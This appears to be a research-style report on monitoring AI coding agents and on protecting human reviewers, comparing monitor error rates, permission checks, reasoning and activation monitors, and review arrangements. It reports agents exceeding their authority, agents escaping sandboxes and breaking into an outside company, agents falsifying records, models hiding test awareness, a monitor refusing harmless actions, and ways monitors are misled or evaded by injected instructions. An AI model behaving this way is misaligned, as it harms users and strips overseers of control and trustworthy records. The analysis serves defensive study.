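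The agents in these cases were trying to finish a task and had no known plan to mislead the monitor. Hiding the agent's explanations from the monitor might therefore help more against an agent that had learned what persuades the monitor.

### The March 2026 results

The monitor's second pass rechecks only what the first pass would block, so it can reduce false alarms but can't catch anything the first pass missed.

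| Test | First pass | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass cleared about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the correct blocks. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, about one in 92 blocks would be correct after the first pass, and about one in six after both. At that rate, for every 100,000 actions, the second pass would clear about 8,100 false alarms and let through about 10 more harmful actions.

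Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", because those 52 actions came from real work. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. Overreach that nobody noticed is probably harder to recognise, so the monitor may miss more of it.

### Mistaking one permission for another

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the agent then issues a force-push, which overwrites the history of the code on a shared server. The monitor identifies the command as dangerous but approves it because of the user's request, without checking whether that request covers overwriting history.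 It can make the same mistake when the user has approved something similar earlier in the session.

Withholding the agent's explanations can't stop a monitor from being misled by the user's own words. It may also make some cases harder to judge. If the agent asks whether to delete two old files and the user replies "yes, go ahead", a monitor that doesn't receive the agent's messages will see the consent but not the question.

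Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the monitor's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm. It has since made some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, impossible to approve in auto mode, so the user has to change modes or run the command personally. This prevents the monitor from misreading the user's consent to them, but it is only practical for actions that users rarely want.

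### The August 2026 results

In the tester study that Anthropic reported in August, the monitor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands regardless of session length, while the testers blocked 13.6%.

The comparison is controlled because the monitor and the testers judged the same commands. But Anthropic didn't report how many harmless commands the monitor blocked in the study, and a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The commands may also have been easier for a monitor to catch than real overreach, which usually grows out of the user's request. The researchers had swapped these commands in, so they probably had little to do with what the tester had asked for.

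Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June, some in auto mode and some with manual approval. Its safety systems had already flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that allow such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval.

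This comparison is observational, so it can't establish that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's guide recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where a mistake does more damage. The rates also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and ten in each were seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though harm was equally common. This could happen if long unattended sessions contain more activity that looks suspicious. But longer sessions also give an agent more chances to do harm, which would make auto mode look worse than it is.

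Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety measures, spent two weeks trying invented attacks on the monitor. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, and Apollo tested it again. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had seen some of these attacks while making the changes. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of that set, the new one missed nearly 8%, so most of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic didn't say whether false alarms rose.

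A second outside company, Trajectory Labs, placed hostile instructions in material that the agent would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, only about one attempt in 1,100 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. In response to these results, the programmer Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation.

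Anthropic arranged the outside tests itself. It also reported that business customers who used auto mode produced about 25% more code changes, so it gains commercially if customers trust the monitor. Some of its evidence is weak, such as the block rate at Gusto, a payroll software company. Anthropic presents the fact that about 10% of sessions there included a block as a sign that the monitor is useful, but at the false-alarm rate from March, a session of 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block from false alarms alone.

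### When the user never stated the limit

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the monitor might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, where the goal was clear but the limits weren't. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all the actions that changed something never reached the monitor, because the agent made the change by editing a file inside the project.

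Even on the 160 actions it did judge, the monitor missed 70.3% of the harmful ones. It blocked the other 29.7%, compared with 31.9% of the harmless ones, so blocking three actions in ten at random would have worked as well. Ji and colleagues think this is consistent with the 17% from March because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks.

A later experiment helps explain the result. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks with the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They recorded each agent's proposed actions, then gave them to the monitors again, changing one thing at a time.

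Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the tool results. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files within a certain range. Under the benchmark's answer, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this limit. When the researchers added a sentence stating which files, owners and projects the request covered, all three monitors improved.

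| Judging the same actions again | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses with the original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Misses with the limits stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| False alarms with the original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| False alarms with the limits stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Misses and false alarms both fell, so the monitors had become better at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones. The columns don't show which product has the best monitor, because each monitor judged its own agent's actions, and Claude Code's agent proposed only 24 harmful ones.

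The improvement is probably close to the best that clearer requests could achieve, because the researchers took the added sentences from the benchmark's own answers, and real users will forget some limits or state them badly. Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. In 384 runs of the same tasks with the added sentences, no agent proposed an action that went too far.

Using a stronger model as the monitor didn't reliably help. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 5 as Claude Code's monitor, misses fell from ten in 24 to one, but Opus 5.5 refused to answer every time it reached the second pass, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On another set of 224 harmless actions, the same change raised false alarms from 23 to 134.

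### The cost of withholding context

Yang and colleagues also tested how withholding tool results affects monitoring, using nine models as monitors and 227 of the recorded actions. When the request didn't state the limits, adding the tool results and up-to-date facts about each target barely changed the overall miss rate, which went from 58% to 59%, but reduced false alarms from 25% to 16%. Knowing that a file belongs to someone else doesn't help a monitor that hasn't been told whether this matters. The effect on misses varied widely between models, with the rate falling from 80% to 56% for Claude Sonnet 5 but rising from 36% to 53% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

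When the request stated the limits, the same additions cut misses from 9% to 1%. Most of the benefit came from the tool results, which matter especially for commands like "cancel job 4127", because the command contains only a number and the job's owner appears in the result of an earlier search. With the limits stated, monitors missed 60% of the wrongful job cancellations without the tool results and 4% with them.

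Withholding tool results therefore does little harm to detection unless the monitor knows the rules, in which case it does a lot. But the tool results in this experiment contained no hostile text, so the 4% doesn't include the extra misses that prompt injection could cause.

A designer can avoid part of this trade-off by having trusted software look up the facts. Auto mode now does this for a few kinds of action. For example, software gives the monitor the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved changes. The agent doesn't write this information, so it can't phrase it persuasively. The lookup should return only specific facts, such as the job's owner, because a free-text description could have come from the agent or an attacker.

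OpenAI shows its monitor more. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's monitor reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and visible updates, and the tool results. It can also look things up for itself, but it doesn't see the agent's private reasoning. It judges only actions that would cross the boundary of a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where the agent can work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's own use in which 720 of 10,000 actions reached the monitor, which refused seven.

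OpenAI's monitor missed 9.7% of a set of synthetic overreaching actions, while Anthropic's missed 17% of a set of real ones. The difference may come from the test cases, since Anthropic's monitor also did much better on synthetic cases than on real ones. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled OpenAI's monitor into approving commands, but they don't say whether the agent's updates contributed. The two companies' results therefore don't show which design is better.

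More information also doesn't help if the monitor gives it too little weight. In one of the tests by Yang and colleagues, Codex's monitor rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Its reasons usually mentioned that the damage would be small or reversible. The low authorisation ratings were correct, but the monitor's rules didn't require it to reject an action on that basis alone.

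### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. The argument for monitoring it is that a model writes its reasoning to solve the problem, but writes an explanation for someone else to read. The reasoning may therefore reveal a plan that the explanation leaves out.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that in almost all of the 24 settings tested, monitors that read a model's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions and final answers. The researchers also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". Monitors improved more when they could read the model's reasoning about the question than when they saw only its reply, which suggests that the models were less open in their replies than in their reasoning.

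These results are compatible with Anthropic's decision to withhold explanations, because explanations and reasoning are different texts. But OpenAI's tests often measured whether a monitor could tell how a model had reached its answer, such as whether it had relied on a hint, which is a different task from deciding whether to allow a deletion.

A model's reasoning would lose its value if the model learned to write it for the monitor. OpenAI found that its reasoning models struggled to control their reasoning even when told that someone was monitoring it. A model can also mislead a monitor unintentionally. Mythos 5 might have done this when it reasoned that a real software maintainer was part of a simulation.

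Newer models may write down less of their reasoning. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The 2025 results may therefore overstate what a monitor would gain from reading the reasoning of current models. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

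A monitor also has to be running to catch anything. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That monitor wasn't running at the time, so this is the company's own estimate. Henry also reports METR's finding that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, all on a small scale. A company that relies on such records needs to store them where the agent can't change them.

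### Reading the model's internal activity

A model's internal activity consists of activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can try to read these directly, which could reveal something the model never wrote down.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to preserve information about the activation. During a check of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

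The descriptions are still written by a model and can be wrong. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward truth or clarity, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. But the agent doesn't write the descriptions to win approval, which removes the most obvious motive for misleading the monitor.

Lindsey writes that Anthropic now runs monitors on its products built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, they are better suited to adding warnings than to deciding alone whether an action should go ahead.

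### Combining monitors

Monitors that read different material are less likely to miss the same actions. Anthropic gives this reason for combining auto mode with a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. An agent that hides its intentions may still propose a command that breaks a rule, while its reasoning may reveal the purpose of a command that looks harmless.

The error rates depend on how the designer combines the two monitors' verdicts. If either monitor can block an action, fewer harmful actions get through, but false alarms accumulate. False alarm rates of 0.4% and 1% could add up to 1.4%. If both monitors must flag an action to block it, more harmful actions get through. Two monitors with unrelated errors that miss 17% and 20% of harmful actions separately would miss about 34% when combined this way.

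Letting either monitor block an action also limits what persuasion can achieve. Suppose the first monitor never sees the agent's explanations, the second does, and neither can overrule the other's block. Even if the agent completely persuades the second monitor, the pair will still catch everything the first would have caught alone. The drawback is that an honest explanation can't reverse the first monitor's mistaken block of a harmless action.

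In Anthropic's tester study, a weak second watcher added little. The monitor blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that the monitor allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the monitor alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands the monitor caught but only 5% of those it missed, so their errors overlapped somewhat, probably because some commands were harder for both to recognise.

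Monitors make the same errors much more often when they all lack the same information. If the user never said that other people's files were off limits, a second monitor reading the same request is no more likely than the first to infer that rule. The 132 actions that broke unstated rules are examples of this problem. The agent's reasoning might reveal uncertainty about whose files they were, but it wouldn't show a monitor what the user wanted, so asking the user would help more than adding a monitor.

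Two monitors can also fail together because they share a model, as with judges that favour their own model's output. They can also both be misled if the agent has falsified a record that both read. A second monitor at the same checkpoint can't catch actions that never reach that checkpoint, such as the file edits that auto mode lets through.

OpenAI covers some of that gap with a monitor that runs after a session has ended. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes how it reads the tool use and reasoning of OpenAI's internal coding agents and sends suspicious cases to people. It can't prevent the first deletion, but it can examine a whole sequence of actions that each looked acceptable on their own.

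Even the same model can catch something new if it looks at the material differently. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses the safety of each conversation immediately after it responds. Since June 2026, this has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. But these were cases of people misusing Claude, and an agent asked to report its own overreach might repeat the mistake that led to it or have a reason to hide it.

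To learn how often two monitors miss the same harmful action, a company has to test both on the same set of harmful actions and count those that both miss, because the overlap can't be calculated from their separate miss rates. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) argue that independent evaluators working inside AI companies should test monitors, since developers often build monitors from their own models. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which offers such evaluations and has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

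## Arrangements that protect the judgement of human reviewers

Monitors can take over most routine checks, but people still have to decide cases that depend on what a user wants or how much risk a company will accept. Reviewers can't read everything the agents write. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read all their agents' output.

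Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies, from compulsory breaks to planted errors. Their position paper draws on older research and adds some new proposals, but it doesn't test any of the remedies on people who supervise agents.

### Fewer and better-chosen requests

Asking reviewers to approve fewer actions reduces their fatigue, and if the company chooses the requests well, a larger share of them will deserve a refusal. The company could, for example, ask only about actions that can't be undone. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, 0.8% of agents' actions seem to be irreversible, so a reviewer would get about eight requests per 1,000 actions. But software has to recognise these actions, which is hard when a harmless-looking command runs a script.

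Another way is to weigh the chance of harm against its cost. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard rule, where F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss:

*refer the action to a person if its probability of harm is at least F / (F + M)*

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a person should review any action with at least a 9% chance of being harmful. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the cut-off falls to 0.1%. An action with a 0.5% chance of harm should therefore go to a reviewer if it could destroy a customer database, but not if it could only destroy a scratch file.

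Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the rule on recorded network traffic and found that it greatly reduced the total cost of errors. The simulated analysts were fixed formulas, though. One referred alerts with a probability of 50% or more, another used a cut-off of 70%, and the proposed rule used 9%. A lower cut-off will nearly always miss fewer attacks, so the simulation supports the arithmetic but can't show how people would respond to the display.

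The company can also decide some cases in advance. Mitchell and colleagues recommend written limits on what an agent may do without approval. Software can enforce some of these limits by refusing the action, however persuasive the agent's explanation is. Letting the agent work in a sandbox removes many of the remaining requests for approval. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

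Plans let a reviewer judge related steps together, before any of them happens. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest batch review, in which the agent completes a unit of work and then presents all the changes at once. This suits edits that the reviewer can still reverse, but it comes too late for a sent email or a deletion. For those, software could compare each action with the approved plan and request approval again when the agent departs from it. No one has yet tested whether people spot more danger in plans than in separate prompts.

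### Ranking alerts by risk

Security teams can choose among alerts using risk-based alerting, which judges how much each alert matters by looking at the alerts around it. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but together on one machine within a day they suggest that malware is stealing data. Teams have reported large benefits since 2018, such as 80% fewer alerts, but these reports are anecdotal.

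In September 2026, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues published what they call the first systematic evaluation of risk-based alerting, *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* They scored alerts on five signs of risk: a high severity level, many alerts close together, many different kinds of alert close together, a rare kind of alert, and irregular timing. They used eight sets of labelled alerts from five environments. One was a real company's network, in which they staged an attack, and the other four were test networks with simulated users.

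Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A random order scores 0.5 and a perfect order scores 1. To test the combined score fairly, they set the weights for each dataset using only the other seven.

| Ranking method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Severity level alone | 0.72 |
| Variety of alerts within about an hour | 0.87 |
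| All five signs combined | 0.92 |
| All five signs combined, using only earlier alerts | 0.75 |

In one dataset, 51 of 1,819 alerts came from an attack. The combined ranking put 50 of them in the top 10%, while ranking by severity alone put about eight there. In another dataset, 44 of 9,186 alerts were true. The combined ranking put 43 of those in the top 10%, compared with about 29 for severity alone.

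The practical benefit may be smaller than it looks in these examples. The 51 alerts came from a single attack campaign, and an analyst might need only one of them to discover it, so the eight that severity ranking found could have been enough. Reviewers would also still be looking for something rare, since about 95% of the alerts in the top 10% were false in the second example.

Timing is a bigger problem for agents. The best ranking uses alerts from both before and after the one it scores, which delays the score by about 30 minutes. That is acceptable for an investigation, but an agent waiting for permission needs an answer sooner. When the ranking uses only earlier alerts, its average falls to 0.75, hardly better than severity. The combined ranking does better on the four datasets that lasted more than three days, averaging 0.89 compared with 0.71 for severity. The other four lasted under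 two hours, which gave the ranking little history to use.

An attacker could also spread the steps of an attack over time, or create decoys that score highly. Decoys that fill the top of a ranked list can hide the real attack completely, whereas a team that picks alerts at random would still have some chance of finding it. This is an exception to Uetz and colleagues' reply that decoys work just as well against a team that doesn't rank its alerts. A company can reduce the risk of missing the real attack by having reviewers read some lower-ranked alerts too.

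The researchers didn't test the ranking on analysts, and they call for studies that do. Their results are good evidence that software can rank more true alerts near the top, but the study didn't measure fatigue or the decisions analysts make about the alerts they read.

### Test cases mixed into the queue

At many airports, software inserts images of guns or bombs into some of the X-rays that baggage screeners see. If a screener misses one, a message explains that it was a test. Mitchell and colleagues propose testing the reviewers of AI agents in the same way, by planting known errors in the agents' output. A company could create these tests safely by changing only the command shown on the reviewer's screen, as Anthropic did in an experiment with paid testers.

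Test cases let a company measure how often a reviewer catches harmful requests, which it can't do from real work alone. Suppose a reviewer handles 300 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. The reviewer will see about three harmful requests in ten working days, and the company may never learn of the ones they approved. Adding six tests a day would give 60 known cases in the same period. If the reviewer catches 70% of them, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points.

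Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. One miss is a poor trigger, because with six tests a day, even a reviewer who catches 80% of them will miss at least one on 74% of days. If the company waits for three misses in a day, it will interrupt this reviewer on about 10% of days, and it will interrupt a tired reviewer who catches half of the tests on about 66% of days.

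Tests may also keep people attentive, since they make dangerous requests less rare and reveal mistakes that reviewers would otherwise never discover. The number of tests needed is uncertain. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers still missed many tools when 2% of the pictures contained one, so six tests in 300 requests, also 2%, might provide a good measurement without improving attention much. Making one request in ten a test would probably improve attention more, but would take about a tenth of the reviewer's time.

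Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests and catch them while missing real harm. They may assume that an alarming request is only a test, so approving a test request should have the same consequences for them as approving a real one. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers with tests is workplace surveillance, which employers could reuse to judge performance, and that a score becomes a worse measure once people have to meet it. They raise the same concerns about tracking how long reviews take or how often a reviewer disagrees with the agent.

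A company can also use the tests to measure detection loss, by attaching the agent's usual kind of explanation to some of them.

### Deciding before reading the agent's case

A reviewer who reads the agent's recommendation first may never form a separate opinion. Mitchell and colleagues advise having reviewers write down their own view before they see the recommendation, which also leaves a record for later audits. Psychologists call a step like this a cognitive forcing function. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to aviation and medicine. In medicine, for example, a doctor might have to consider another diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

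Experiments on AI advice have had mixed results. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), in tasks with a single decision, withholding the AI's recommendation or making people commit to an answer first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But in a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent, none of three methods meant to force more careful thinking reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations. The methods were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. A study of this size could miss a small benefit, but its result gives reason to doubt that asking reviewers one extra question will fix the problem.

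People also dislike being slowed down. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes earlier work in which stricter methods improved decisions but made the system less pleasant to use. A company that adjusts its review screen to please users could remove the parts that improve their decisions. A reviewer facing hundreds of prompts might also start answering "refuse or approve?" as automatically as they once clicked "approve".

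In the coin-flip study, analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time. KIberblick reports that the study's researchers suggest having agents ask for the person's assessment first. But most analysts who had already taken a side still switched when the agent disagreed. They hadn't formally recorded a decision, and neither option was wrong, so reviewers of dangerous actions might be less likely to switch. Even if they do switch, a recorded first decision lets the company see the change. The company could then require a second reviewer whenever someone moves from refusal to approval after reading the agent's explanation.

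The researchers also suggest that agents present the strongest case for each option. For a permission request, a separate model could write the case for refusing. This would suit the few requests where the user's intention is unclear. Doing this for every request would produce hundreds of objections to harmless actions, and reviewers would soon learn to skip them. Mitchell and colleagues instead propose short questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

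Reviewers also need something to check the agent's account against. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. If an agent says that a folder contains only temporary files, a reviewer who has to search the folder will probably accept the claim without checking. A list of the files, their owners and the dates of last use makes the claim easy to check. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should produce the list, since an agent that is wrong about the folder may also list its contents wrongly.

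### Rotation, expiry dates and a second reviewer

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides field evidence that people reviewing code from AI agents change their behaviour as they get used to an agent. Approval rates rose over time by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub's Copilot and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of the agent Devin. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five points, the rate rose for 65% and fell for 35%.

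Better code or well-earned trust could also raise approval rates. The researchers think habituation is the better explanation, based on how much effort reviewers put into their comments, but add that the practical outcome is the same either way. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. Someone new may notice more if the current reviewers have stopped looking, but replacing reviewers who have correctly learned which changes are safe wastes that knowledge. A company could find out which is happening by having an independent engineer recheck a sample of approvals from early and late in each reviewer's time with the agent.

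The researchers recommend rotating reviewers, taking a second look at long runs of approvals by one person, and showing reviewers charts of their own approval rates next to later defects, but they didn't test any of these measures. The evidence for breaks is older and better. In Mackworth's clock experiment, a half-hour break fully restored performance. But Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so rest alone won't be enough.

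Expiry dates can keep exceptions from accumulating in detection rules and standing permissions. A permission with a 90-day limit ends unless someone renews it. A team with 40 such permissions would face about three renewals a week. Each renewal request should show what the permission allowed during those 90 days, or people will probably renew it without thinking. This remedy is inferred from the evidence on exclusions and has not been tested directly.

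A second reviewer helps most when both are careful and make different mistakes. If each misses 30% of harmful actions and their errors are unrelated, both will miss 9%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and starts missing half, both will miss 25%, which is only slightly better than the 30% missed by one careful reviewer. Two reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would both miss about 75%. The second reviewer should therefore decide without seeing the first one's decision, and each should be accountable for their own decision. This takes twice the time, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest an additional review only for consequential actions.

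They also recommend that nobody grant an approval they benefit from, and that employers drop productivity targets that punish careful review. With coding agents, the reviewer is usually the developer who wants the work finished. An outside reviewer has less reason to hurry but knows less about the project. Either way, a refusal has to stand until something relevant changes, because repeated requests can succeed, as they did when Uber's contractor accepted a login request after refusing several. Reviewers also need someone to call when they are pressed to approve something, which the lone maintainer of XZ Utils didn't have.

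### A legal duty to oversee

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or another physical trait, two competent people must usually confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

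These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent isn't on the list, so most teams can use Article 14 as an example but aren't bound by it.

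Reviewers who know about automation bias can still succumb to it. A company could train its reviewers, give them a stop button and log an approval for every action, and they might still catch no more than Anthropic's testers did. The log wouldn't show whether anyone had checked the actions before approving them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that oversight can become overloaded, without anyone noticing, long before a failure gets through.

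A duty can still help, because it gives reviewers a reason to demand time and authority and makes it harder for a company to abolish the job when agents become faster. Penalties seem less likely to make reviewers more attentive. Some security analysts forwarded doubtful alarms because they feared a fine, which suggests that liability can make people flag more of everything without making them better at recognising harm. A regulator that wants attentive reviewers would do better to ask for measurements, such as the share of test cases that reviewers catch at the end of a shift.

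*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) discusses overseeing an agent by approving single actions, steering it while it works, and auditing it afterwards. An auditor has more time than someone answering an approval prompt and can compare the agent's account with what it did.

### A review process for one coding agent

Suppose a software company has an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day and can reach a shared code server and a customer database. If the 0.8% figure holds there, about 16 actions a day would be irreversible. The company might combine the remedies as follows.

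| Step | Problem it addresses | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves a plan that names the files, owners and servers the agent may touch | Unstated limits | Evidence for monitors, inference for people |
| The agent does reversible work in a sandbox without asking | Too many requests | Evidence that long sessions go with more misses, inference that fewer requests will help |
| Software refuses to send passwords outside the company or delete backups | Persuasion and pressure | Inference |
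| A monitor like auto mode's, which doesn't read the agent's explanations, checks what leaves the sandbox | Inattention and persuasion | Evidence that a monitor caught more than people, inference that hiding explanations was the reason |
| An engineer from another team reviews irreversible actions, using facts gathered by software | Pressure to approve and unchecked claims | Evidence for easily checked facts, inference for the outside engineer |
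| The engineer decides, then reads the agent's explanation | Anchoring | Mixed evidence |
| A change from refusal to approval goes to a second engineer, who decides independently | Persuasion | Inference |
| The reviewer gets two test requests a day | Unknown miss rate | Sound as measurement, inference as an aid to attention |
| Reviewers rotate weekly, and permissions expire after 90 days | Habituation and forgotten exceptions | Evidence for the problems, inference for the remedies |

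The agent might ask to delete a database table called `orders_old`. The reviewer sees the user's request to remove leftovers from a recent move to new software, the exact command, and a note from the database that a billing program read the table yesterday. The reviewer refuses. The screen shows the agent's explanation that the table is an unused leftover only after the reviewer has decided. The reviewer can then compare that claim with the note and keep the refusal. Someone who had read the explanation first might have taken the word "old" in the table's name as confirmation.

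At three minutes each, the 16 real requests and two tests would take 54 minutes a day. Reviewing all 2,000 actions for 20 seconds each would take 11 hours. The time saved depends on the sandbox, the fixed rules and the monitor handling the other 1,984 actions well, so an engineer should also check a random sample of those against the raw logs each week.

The company can test some of the inferences as it works. For example, it could attach a persuasive explanation to each test request and choose at random whether the reviewer sees it before or after deciding. If reviewers catch 80% of the tests when they decide first and 60% when they read the explanation first, the company would need about 160 tests to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take about four months at two tests per working day.
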